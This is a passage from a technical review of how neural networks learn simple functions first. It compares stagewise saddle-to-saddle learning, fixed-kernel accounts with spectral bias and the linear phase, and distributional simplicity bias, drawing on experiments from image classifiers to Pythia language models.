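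The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Adding units hardly affected linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more units.

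This account also suggests a reason for the linear phase. If a two-class score depends on a single ReLU neuron plus a constant, it changes sign at a flat boundary, just like a linear classifier. A fully connected ReLU network that starts with one effective neuron would start as a linear classifier and bend its boundary only when it gained a second effective neuron. By contrast, deep linear networks can't explain the transition from linear to nonlinear functions, because they remain linear throughout training. The image networks in the 2019 experiments were convolutional and started from standard random weights, so the one-neuron explanation doesn't apply to them directly.

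The mathematical analysis of the stages is still mostly limited to two-layer networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham's results on stopping points and narrow behaviour hold for deep networks, but their analysis of the path between saddles covers only two-layer linear and quadratic cases, and parts of it are heuristic. They also found stages in simulations of some deeper networks. They expect that tanh networks generally won't show the full pattern, although tanh is almost linear near zero and the weights line up in a single direction early on. Several tanh neurons pointing the same way with different sizes do not act as a single neuron, so the network isn't guided to the next saddle.

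In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the first stage of training in deep ReLU networks with small starting weights. They prove that along the best route away from the saddle at zero, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since the factor is only 2 at layer 16. They suggest that later stages follow the same saddle-to-saddle pattern, but do not prove it.

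### Stages at ordinary starting weights

Standard networks usually start from larger random weights than these theories assume, and their loss often falls smoothly. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their account may apply only in some regimes. They also cite work suggesting that a smooth curve can be the sum of many small transitions, too close together to see. That is plausible for a large network learning thousands of components, but a network that learns everything at once can produce the same curve. Distinguishing the two requires tracking the components separately, as in the simulations of linear networks and modular addition.

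Zhang, Saxe and Latham varied the size of the starting weights. At intermediate sizes, the plateaus became less pronounced, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A linear network with large, low-rank starting weights also learned in stages after an initial rapid drop in the loss. The stages generally disappeared when the large weights were random in every direction, which is closer to common practice.

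## The rival account: all components are learned at once, at different speeds

When stages disappear at ordinary starting weights, there is a simpler explanation for why a network learns simple functions first. It may start learning every component of the target at the first step, but learn some faster than others.

### A separate speed for each component

This is exactly what happens if the tangent kernel stays constant during training. Theorists call such training "lazy", because the weights barely move. With squared loss and gradient flow on the full dataset, the residuals at the training examples, collected in a list $r$, change at the rate

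$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Kr$$

where $K$ is the table of kernel values for every pair of training examples. Some patterns of residuals keep their shape under this equation and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $K$, and each shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Any set of residuals is a sum of such patterns. If $c_i$ is the initial amount of each, then

$$r(t) = \sum_i c_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}\, v_i$$

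The table shows how much of three components remains at different times.

| Eigenvalue | Time 3 | Time 30 | Time 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

All three components start shrinking immediately, and each shrinks fastest at the start. Removing one from the target would not change the other rows, and making one ten times larger would not change its percentages.

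The straight line fitted earlier to the points at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ is a small example. Its kernel has two positive eigenvalues, about 4.20 and 0.30, and two that are zero. The residuals 1, −1, −1, 1 left by the best line belong to a zero eigenvalue, so training never reduces them. The two error components with positive eigenvalues shrink steadily, yet the prediction at $x = 1$ first rises and then falls, because they move it in opposite directions and one shrinks faster.

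Stopping training at time $t$ acts roughly as a cutoff, because the model has learned the components with eigenvalues well above $1/t$ and has hardly begun to learn those well below it. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), which applies this analysis to diffusion models, points out that a gap between eigenvalues therefore produces a gap between the times at which the model learns the corresponding components.

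Such a gap can make training look much like boosting. Take two components of equal size, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. At the start, each correction contains 100 times as much of the fast component as of the slow one. The amounts are equal at time 4.65, and after that the corrections are mostly the slow component, because little of the fast residual is left. If the fast component is the simpler one, the corrections go from simple to complex even though the kernel never changes. So finding that the differences between successive saved copies of a network become more complex would not be enough to tell boosting from a fixed kernel.

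### Why linear functions are the fastest

The 2019 experiments left open why networks begin with a nearly linear function. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, gave an answer for networks with two layers. They proved that early in training, such a network makes almost the same predictions as a linear model trained at the same learning rate. The theorem for training the first layer has these conditions:

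- The inputs have $d$ coordinates with mean zero, where $d$ is large. No direction has a disproportionate share of the variance, and a linear transformation makes the coordinates independent, without heavy tails.
- The number of examples and the number of neurons are both at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and ¼. With $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 160, ignoring constants.
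- The labels are bounded. They can otherwise be anything, including random.
- Training uses squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, and the network's output starts at exactly zero.

With learning rate $\eta$, the network and the linear model stay close for a number of steps proportional to $d\log d/\eta$. Over these steps, the mean squared difference between them is at most on the order of a negative power of $d$, so it vanishes as the dimension grows. If the inputs also vary appreciably in every direction, the network stays close to the linear model until the linear model is close to its optimum, as in the 2019 linear phase.

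When the second layer also trains, the comparison model needs one extra feature, which depends on the length of the input. This feature often has no visible effect, because random inputs in many dimensions have nearly the same length. Some activation functions also require a wider network, with width of order $d^{2+\alpha}$.

The reason lies in the kernel at the start of training. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ of typical length, it depends mainly on $s = \langle x,x'\rangle/d$, their average product per coordinate, and one can expand it as

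$$h(s) = h(0) + h'(0)\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(0)\,s^2 + \dots$$

For two random inputs, $s$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 100$, that makes $s$ about 0.1 and $s^2$ about 0.01.

Small entries could still add up over millions of pairs of examples, so comparing learning speeds requires comparing eigenvalues. The linear term spreads its strength over $d$ patterns, one for each input direction, and the quadratic term over about $d^2/2$, roughly one for each pair of inputs. Each quadratic pattern therefore has an eigenvalue about $d$ times smaller than a linear one, ignoring constants. If the eigenvalues differ by a factor of exactly 100, the model has learned under 5% of the quadratic components by the time it has learned 99% of the linear ones.

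Hu and colleagues' proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the network's kernel and the linear one. The more obvious bound, based on the sum of the squared entries, is as large as the linear part itself, so it would not show that the two kernels are close.

### How well the linear model tracks real training

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on 50-dimensional synthetic data. They trained a two-layer network of 256 neurons on 20,000 examples labeled by a smaller network. For the first 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model, and the two models' outputs matched even on individual test examples. After that, the linear model stopped improving while the network continued to improve. In further runs, the discrepancy between the two models shrank as the input dimension increased.

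They then trained two deeper networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to distinguish cats from horses in CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They split the error on the test images into a part that a linear function of the pixels could remove and a part that it could not. For about 1,000 steps, the networks and the linear model had almost identical errors, and the networks reduced the second part only afterwards.

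This is stronger evidence for a linear phase than performance correlation, the 2019 measure, because it compares the two models' full outputs at each step rather than only whether their correct answers coincide. But the theorem guarantees agreement only where the data lie, so the network may still be far from linear elsewhere.

The explanation is weakest for the networks in the 2019 image experiments, which were convolutional and used full-size photographs. In tests by Hu and colleagues on full-size MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, agreement was very good except for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it ended sooner. Their theoretical result for convolutional networks covers only one layer of infinite width on one-dimensional inputs. It also requires each filter to cover more than about $\sqrt{d}$ of the $d$ inputs, which is 32 out of 1,024, while a common 3-by-3 filter covers only 9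 pixels. Photographs violate the condition on variance too, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance.

The theorem covers only the linear phase. It allows the kernel to change later, and Hu and colleagues note that at practical widths the kernel usually moves far from its initial value. A linear phase is therefore compatible with later stagewise learning and does not by itself favour either account.

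### Higher degrees with a fixed kernel

*The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) follows learning with a fixed kernel beyond the linear phase. It considers inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs. With unlimited data, the model at any time between $d^j$ and $d^{j+1}$ is close to the best degree-$j$ polynomial approximation of the target. If $d = 100$, then in the paper's time units the model is close to the best linear function from time 100 to 10,000, and to the best quadratic function from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

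This comes very close to Conjecture 1 of the 2019 paper, with polynomial degree as the measure of complexity. The functions form a sequence, each explains the model for a long period, and the later ones contain the earlier ones. Yet no component depends on another being learned first, and the kernel never adapts to the task. An ordered sequence of functions therefore does not prove that training builds later components on earlier ones.

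With limited data, the number of training examples limits the degree a model can learn. If that number lies between $d^s$ and $d^{s+1}$, predictions on new inputs stop improving at degree $s$, and the model memorizes the rest of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the number of examples lies between $d$ and $d^2$. If photographs were spread evenly over a sphere, a fixed kernel could not generalize beyond a linear function. The ResNet in the 2019 experiments got over 90% on a task where the best linear classifier gets 58%. Photographs vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have pixels, which relaxes this limit, but the ResNet may also have done better by changing its kernel.

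### Spectral bias

The best-known evidence for different speeds concerns frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They tracked how much of each wave the network's output contained and found that the network learned the lowest frequencies first.

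In a second version of the experiment, the amplitudes increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest wave to 1 for the highest, but the network still learned the low frequencies first. This order fits poorly with a simple boosting account in which the weak learners are single waves. Boosting would start with the highest wave, because fitting it removes 100 times as much squared error as fitting the lowest. The order also differs from that in two-layer linear networks, which learn stronger components sooner. With a fixed kernel, a component's amplitude does not affect how fast it is learned, so the observed order would follow if the kernel's eigenvalues fall with frequency.

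For data spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) predicts that the time a very wide, shallow ReLU network takes to learn a wave grows with the square of the wave's frequency, so a frequency of 50 takes 100 times as long as a frequency of 5. The differences in learning time are even larger for smooth activation functions, whose eigenvalues fall exponentially with frequency, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026).

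Low-frequency functions are not always learned quickly, however. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks* also shows that two-layer networks cannot learn some simple, low-frequency functions at all if their neurons have no constant terms.

Rahaman and colleagues instead attribute the different speeds to growth in the weights. A ReLU network needs large weights for its output to vary rapidly, and training increases the weights only gradually. In their experiment, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. This result supports the claim that components are learned at different speeds, but does not show that a fixed kernel causes the difference.

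Measuring frequency is much harder for images, because a full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel values is impractical. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found two ways to avoid computing one. The frequency they measured is how rapidly the label changes with the input, which is unrelated to whether an image contains fine detail.

1. In the projection method, they measured frequency along a single direction, the one in which the training images vary most.
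2. In the filtering method, they replaced each label by a weighted average of the labels of nearby images. The average is the low-frequency part, and what remains is the high-frequency part.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both methods showed low frequencies converging first. The filtering tests included VGG16, a standard deep image network. Xu and colleagues also found that high frequencies converge first in the Jacobi method, a classical way to solve equations by repeatedly correcting errors. Repeatedly correcting residuals is therefore not enough to make a method fit smooth functions first.

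Rahaman and colleagues added a wave-like disturbance to the labels of two classes of MNIST images. Low-frequency disturbances hurt performance on the clean labels, while high-frequency ones hardly affected the best score reached during training. The network fitted the true labels first and the high-frequency disturbance later. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) detected the bias in modern classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but also found that lower frequency is not always better. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower ones near the examples of each class.

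### One rule, two kinds of simplicity

Under a fixed kernel, spectral bias and the linear phase both occur because components with larger eigenvalues are learned faster. The form of these components depends on the inputs. They are low-frequency waves when the inputs lie on a circle, and linear functions, followed by quadratic ones, when the inputs are spread over many dimensions.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds that in very deep networks, under some assumptions, the eigenvectors of the kernel line up with the main directions of variation in the dataset. The first functions a network learns would then be linear functions along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The usual preference for low frequencies is a special case that appears when the inputs are themselves waves of a certain kind.

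The order therefore depends partly on the data, which is why neither finding implies the other. A low-frequency wave in one dimension can be far from linear, and a network can take a long time to learn a linear function of image pixels if the function depends on a direction along which the images vary little.

### How the same network can do either

The two-layer linear network described earlier can behave in both ways. For a mode of strength $s$ with weights $a$ and $b$, the earlier equations combine into a single one for the learned strength $u = ab$:

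$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)\,(s-u)$$

The factor $a^2+b^2$ is the tangent kernel for this mode. Suppose $s = 4$. If the weights start equal and their product is 0.001, the kernel starts at 0.002 and grows to 8. This growth produces the long plateau and the sudden rise. If instead $a$ starts at 10 and $b$ at zero, the kernel stays almost constant, starting at 100 and ending at about 100.3, and the residual shrinks as $e^{-100t}$ with no plateau.

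In the second case, a mode of strength 1 would learn at nearly the same rate as one of strength 4. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) finds this change in exact solutions for linear networks. As the imbalance between the two layers' weights grows, the learning curves change from S-shapes to exponentials, and the network stops learning the most prominent features first. The lazy regime therefore produces a learning order only if the eigenvalues differ at the start.

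*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) distinguishes the two regimes by where training starts. A lazy network starts close to a solution and far from any saddle, while a network that learns in stages starts close to a saddle and relatively far from a solution. Most real networks probably lie somewhere in between, so whether different rates or separate stages describe their learning better depends partly on how much the kernel changes during training.

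### Where the predictions differ

The accounts make different predictions about four things:

| | Fixed kernel | Stagewise learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss over time | Falls fastest at the start and keeps slowing down | Stays flat, then drops suddenly, often several times |
| Smaller starting weights | No effect as long as the kernel stays fixed relative to the learning rate | Longer and more distinct plateaus |
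| Making a component larger | Same percentage learned at every moment | Learned sooner, in the linear models |
| Removing an easy component | No effect on the harder ones | Can greatly delay the harder ones, if they depend on it |

The first prediction is easy to misread. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the training loss under gradient flow is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i^2\, e^{-2\lambda_i t}$$

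up to a constant factor. Each term flattens out as time passes, so the sum can never drop more steeply after a flat stretch. But this holds only on an ordinary time axis. On a logarithmic one, even a single exponential looks flat at first and then drops, and widely spaced eigenvalues produce a staircase, as in the results of Ghosh and colleagues. A staircase on a logarithmic axis is therefore not evidence of stages.

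Not every stagewise theory makes the last prediction. In a linear network with separate modes, removing the strongest mode leaves the others unchanged. The test measures whether components depend on one another, which matters more for the boosting hypothesis than whether the loss has plateaus.

### Changing the starting scale

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tested the first two predictions on realistic networks. They divided each network's output by a constant $\gamma$, varied from 0.00001 to 100,000. When $\gamma$ is small, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the targets, so the network is lazy, whereas a large $\gamma$ means the weights have to change a lot. The team trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers with plain SGD, using fresh images at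 every step so that overfitting would not affect the results.

At small $\gamma$, the loss curves agreed with kernel theory, and networks with different small values of $\gamma$ behaved alike once the learning rate was adjusted. At large $\gamma$, the loss had a long plateau followed by a drop, and sometimes more steps after that. The kernel of the final layer aligned with the task during the plateau. A fixed kernel cannot do this, so the alignment adds to the evidence from the loss curve that these networks depart from kernel theory. The alignment also resembles the alternating account of stagewise learning, where dormant neurons turn towards a useful direction before they visibly affect the output.

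The same architectures can therefore learn in either way. With enough training, networks with large $\gamma$ matched or exceeded the accuracy of those with $\gamma = 1$, so stagewise learning is not limited to badly tuned networks. However, the results do not show which regime the 2019 networks were in. Standard starting weights lead to a fixed kernel only as the width goes to infinity, and networks of practical width depart from that limit.

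A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out stages either. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides training into stages using a separate measure, which estimates how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. Two of the stage boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss for small transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in their input, but the boundaries for two-layer language models were not.

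### Removing the easy part

The cleanest evidence against independent components comes from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*. They trained the same five-layer ReLU ResNet on two targets, with 30 random inputs of +1 or −1:

$$\text{staircase: } x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10} \qquad \text{product alone: } x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

With a fixed kernel that treats all inputs alike, each product is an eigenvector when data are plentiful. The network would then learn the degree-10 product at the same speed whether the target was the staircase or that product alone. In the experiment, it learned the staircase almost perfectly, acquiring the products in order of degree, but made no meaningful progress on the product alone. Since the architecture and training settings were identical, the lower-degree products must have made the degree-10 product learnable.

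*The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that SGD on a two-layer network can learn suitable targets of this kind from far fewer examples than any fixed kernel or other linear method with fixed features.

A visual task provides some evidence of similar behaviour. In *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a model that had to colour connected nodes in an image first learned to colour the two neighbours of the starting node, then nodes farther away. Different learning speeds could also produce this order, but each step becomes a local task only after the model has learned the previous one.

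It is less clear how much real classification depends on such stepping stones. The 2019 ResNet did well on the arbitrary split of CIFAR-10, where a linear classifier is only slightly better than chance. This suggests the later components need little help from the linear one, but even a weak linear signal could be enough to get them started. A more direct test would be to choose labels that a linear classifier predicts no better than chance and measure whether the network then takes longer to learn the same nonlinear rule.

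### Failures of the fixed-kernel approximation

A fixed kernel describes most networks poorly over a full training run. Jeffares and colleagues found that a single linear approximation around the starting weights had a large error, which suggests that much of what happens in training comes from changes in the kernel. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the kernel account of spectral bias as an explanation "for certain situations".

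Quintin, in a LessWrong roundup of research on the biases of SGD, describes experiments in which the kernel gradually aligned with the training labels. This alignment increases the eigenvalues of the patterns that matter for the task, so how fast the network learns each component depends on what it has already learned. Quintin also reports that kernels can still rank tasks by how easily a network learns them, although they estimate its actual performance poorly. Kernels measured at single moments in training also don't capture how performance scales over many steps.

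That combination fits the other evidence. The initial kernel predicts well what a network learns first, and it may be enough to explain the linear phase, at least in fully connected networks. It is much worse at predicting how the network learns later components, whose speeds can change as the kernel changes during training.

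## The account from data: simple statistics are learned first

The inputs help determine which functions a network learns quickly under a fixed kernel, but a third account explains the whole order of learning in terms of the data. It holds that a network's predictions depend at first on only a few statistics of the training set, and on more complex ones as training continues. Researchers call this distributional simplicity bias.

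The simplest statistic is how often each label occurs. The next simplest is the average input for each class, followed by the covariances, which measure how pairs of input features vary together within a class. Higher-order statistics involve three or more features at once.

When the inputs are random, each +1 or −1, and the label is a product of some of them, the number of inputs in the product determines which statistic distinguishes the classes. If the label is $x_1$, the average of $x_1$ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. If the label is $x_1x_2$, every input averages zero in both classes, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in one class and always disagree in the other, so their covariance differs between the classes. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, the averages and covariances are the same in both classes, and only the average of the triple product differs.

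### The constant response

A network that gives the same output for every input can still lower its loss by choosing the best constant, which for squared loss is the average label. Friedman's gradient boosting algorithm starts from this constant by design. SGD has no such step, but Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that early in training, networks also gave almost the same output for every input, close to the average label.

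The main task had eight inputs, with labels at three levels of a hierarchy. For example, the best constant answer is 0.5 for a top-level label that applies to half of the inputs, and 0.125 for a bottom-level label that applies to one.

In the two-layer linear networks described earlier, stronger modes grow faster. A bias term, the constant added to a weighted sum, acts as an extra input that always equals 1. This input strengthens the mode that links what all the inputs have in common to the average label. Rubruck and colleagues prove that this mode is the strongest under symmetry conditions that their task satisfies, so the network learns it first even if the bias starts at zero. In the tangent kernel, the bias adds the same amount for every pair of examples, so a step on one example shifts all the predictions together.

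Correlated inputs can have the same effect without bias terms. Convolutional networks with no biases still moved towards the constant answer on MNIST, where images of different digits overlap heavily. This tendency disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues removed the correlations between classes by giving each digit class its own part of a larger image.

The researchers also gave the hierarchical task to people. Ten participants learned which three plants belonged to each of eight planets, in three sessions of about an hour on separate days, with feedback after every trial. The score was how often participants correctly left a plant unselected. Chance performance was the same at all three levels of the hierarchy, but someone who answers by frequency selects the common, top-level plants too often, which lowers the score at that level. The top-level score dropped early in training, as it did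 for convolutional networks and for linear networks with bias terms, but not for linear networks without them. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

The similarity in behaviour is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because choosing common plants is a sensible guess for anyone who doesn't yet know the answer. Rubruck and colleagues also note that they cannot tell whether people behave this way because of something like a bias term or because of correlations among the stimuli.

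A constant stage is compatible with the linear phase and would come before it. The 2019 experiments could not have detected a constant stage because a constant prediction carries no information about the label, so it adds nothing to performance correlation.

### Averages, covariances and higher orders in one neuron

The theory for the next steps comes from Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They studied a single neuron that separates two classes, and expanded its average training update in powers of its score. In the lowest-order term, each example pushes the weights by a multiple of its label times its input. Averaged over the data, this points the weights along the difference between the class averages:

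$$w \propto \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

With the next term included, the weights settle at

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. This classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, gives less weight to noisy inputs. Suppose two normally distributed classes have averages (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two inputs are uncorrelated within each class, with variances 1 and 9. The first rule weights both inputs equally and is right 74% of the time. The second gives the noisy input one ninth of the weight of the other and is right 85% of the time.

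No classifier can do better on these two classes. In Refinetti and colleagues' own data, each class filled a rectangle in two of the input dimensions, and the remaining dimensions were noise. A straight line could separate the rectangles perfectly, but the one given by Fisher's discriminant did not. The second-order term of the expansion adds no new statistics. The third-order term adds the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the fourth-order statistics that averages and covariances do not determine. This cumulant is zero for a normal distribution, but for the rectangles it turns the weights towards the perfect boundary.

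During training, the neuron aligned first with the difference between averages and then with Fisher's discriminant, and eventually reached zero test error. Refinetti and colleagues also trained identical neurons on two Gaussian copies of the data, one that matched only the averages and one that matched both the averages and the covariances. When tested on the original rectangles, all three neurons performed equally well at first. The neuron trained on the averages-only copy fell behind first, and the one trained on the other copy fell behind later.

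### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

This calculation does not extend even to two-layer networks, but the experiment with copies can be run on much deeper ones. Refinetti and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on several artificial copies of it, starting from the same weights each time, and tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

| Copy | What it preserves | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
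|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Averages and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative adversarial networks, one per class | Also some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by a classifier | More higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set. The networks trained for 200 epochs, or roughly 78,000 steps, so even the best copy fell behind within the first 3% of training.

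Refinetti and colleagues had to use image generators for the copies above second order, because no distribution has non-zero cumulants up to the third or fourth order and zeros beyond. The copies are therefore not a clean sequence of second-, third- and fourth-order approximations. The two generators' images probably also differ from each other and from real photographs in their third- and fourth-order cumulants. If a network used all of this information as soon as it went beyond covariances, the curves for both generators should have separated from the real one soon after the Gaussian curve did. Both stayed close to the real curve much longer, which suggests that only part of the higher-order information matters at that stage.

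The same order appeared in a fully connected network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet that had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The ResNet's starting weights were large and strongly correlated, which suggests that the order does not depend on random starting weights. Random weights might favour simple statistics because a sum of many randomly weighted inputs is close to normally distributed.

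Another control used a two-class version of CIFAR-10. One convolutional network trained on two Gaussians, one per class, and another trained on ten, one for each original category. Both fell behind the network trained on real images, and they did so at the same step. The real images' advantage at that point therefore seems to come from higher-order statistics rather than from a more detailed set of averages and covariances.

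*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same bias in networks that learn to remove noise from images, so the bias does not depend on class labels. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates the statistics more cleanly by writing each image as a sum of waves. For image patches, the amplitudes of the waves determine the pairwise correlations, and only the phases carry higher-order information. Networks learned to use the amplitudes before the phases. This result differs from spectral bias, which concerns the waves that make up the learned function rather than the image.

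Training on copies shows that simple statistics are enough to reach a certain accuracy. A network trained on real photographs may use more than those statistics even if its accuracy is the same, since two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes.

### Testing on edited images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real data and testing on artificial data. They reasoned that if a network relies only on low-order statistics, giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should make the network assign them to the second class. Removing all higher-order information should also leave its performance unharmed.

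For the first criterion, Belrose and colleagues changed each image as little as possible while giving its class the average and covariance of the target class. For a single pixel, this means shifting and rescaling its values. If a pixel has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the original class, and an average of 140 and a standard deviation of 10 in the target class, a value of 120 becomes 150. The full method does this for all pixels jointly. A simpler version adjusts each pixel separately and leaves most correlations between pixels intact. When they used the simpler version to give a photograph of a Pekinese the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures, the fur turned slightly red, but the dog was still easy to recognize.

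Each network's score was how often it chose the target class. A network that recognized the original object would score well below the 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, every architecture scored well above 10% early in training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, exceeded 40% on images with edited averages and covariances after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps.

For the second criterion, Belrose and colleagues generated images that matched the chosen statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. If only averages and covariances are fixed, and pixels can take any value, the images follow a Gaussian distribution. They also generated some images with pixels kept within their valid range, and others with each pixel drawn independently. On CIFAR-10 these images look nothing like their classes. Yet on some datasets, early in training, some networks classified the independent-pixel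 images more accurately than real ones. Accuracy on the independent-pixel images peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances.

Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often to below chance, so the loss on them followed a U-shaped curve. On MNIST the later rise in loss was small, probably because averages and covariances are enough to generate recognizable digits. Network size made little difference. The tests included a network trained by SGD with momentum and networks trained with AdamW.

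The falling part of the curve is the better evidence for distributional simplicity bias, because the network improves on artificial images that contain only simple statistics. The rising part shows that its predictions now also depend on structure that the artificial images lack, but it does not show that the network has stopped using averages and covariances on real photographs.

Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason for the order. For a single input $x$ with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, one can write the expected loss as

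$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\mu)\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

Each term after the first multiplies a statistic of the data by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it. The factors ½, ⅙ and so on shrink quickly, and for inputs between 0 and 1 the higher-order statistics also tend to be small. Low-order terms should therefore dominate at the start, and training should increase the higher-order terms roughly in order. This argument is heuristic. It assumes that the sensitivities are well behaved at the start, and it applies to ReLU networks only through smooth approximations.

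### From pixels to words

Text has no obvious averages or covariances, but it has n-gram frequencies. A unigram frequency is how often a token (a word or part of a word) occurs, a bigram frequency is how often one particular token directly follows another, and so on. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the same kind of statistic as the moments of an image.

The proof represents each position in a text as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in that position is 1, and the rest are 0. The product of the entry for "the" in position 1 and the entry for "cat" in position 2 is 1 if the text begins "the cat" and 0 otherwise, so its average over many texts is the frequency of "the cat" in those positions. Averaging a product of three entries likewise gives the frequency of a combination of three tokens, which need not be adjacent. Language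 models convert tokens into vectors called embeddings, and a second theorem shows that two collections of text with the same n-gram statistics up to order $k$ have embeddings with the same moments up to order $k$.

Belrose and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints, on random text generated from unigram and bigram frequencies. The loss on unigram text reached its minimum before the loss on bigram text did, and both minima came between training steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose, as they had for images, until about step 1,000.

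After that, both losses fell again in the larger models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss now decreased from the start to the end of a sequence, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics of the random text as it processed the sequence. The U shape did not appear on text generated from 3-gram or 4-gram frequencies, where the loss never rose, though it levelled off for a while on 3-grams.

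Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in ordinary sentences. They compared the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints assigned to words in context with the words' n-gram probabilities. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers, Mamba and RWKV. In every kind of model, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probability, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models.

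They also predicted the models' log-probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. This revealed three phases:

1. The influence of word frequency rises sharply, and so does that of similarity in meaning.
2. The influence of word frequency falls while that of 5-grams rises.
3. All three change more slowly and begin to stabilize.

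The three predictors together explained up to 98% of the variance, but that figure comes from the end of the first phase, when the models did little more than predict common words. The share then dropped, though it never fell below half, even for the largest models. Late in training, word frequency still had some influence beyond what 5-grams could account for.

Michaelov and colleagues compared architectures directly by training 18 small models on identical data in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models' predictions was at least 0.93, even across architectures. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may mainly determine the phases. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for large models of those types.

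### Interactions among many words

N-grams cover only neighbouring words. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues looked at interactions among words anywhere in a passage. They built a simplified transformer whose depth limits how many words can interact at once. With $n$ layers, the limit is $2^{n-1}+1$ words, which gives 3, 9 and 33 words for 2, 4 and 6 layers.

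They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to rewrite passages word by word. The three-word version produced phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained a standard transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the rewritten passages throughout training.

Until about step 6,000, the model's loss was the same on all versions. The loss had nearly stopped improving by step 10,000 on the three-word version and by step 30,000 on the nine-word version. On the 33-word version, it was still improving at the end of training, around step 100,000. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word, showed the same order.

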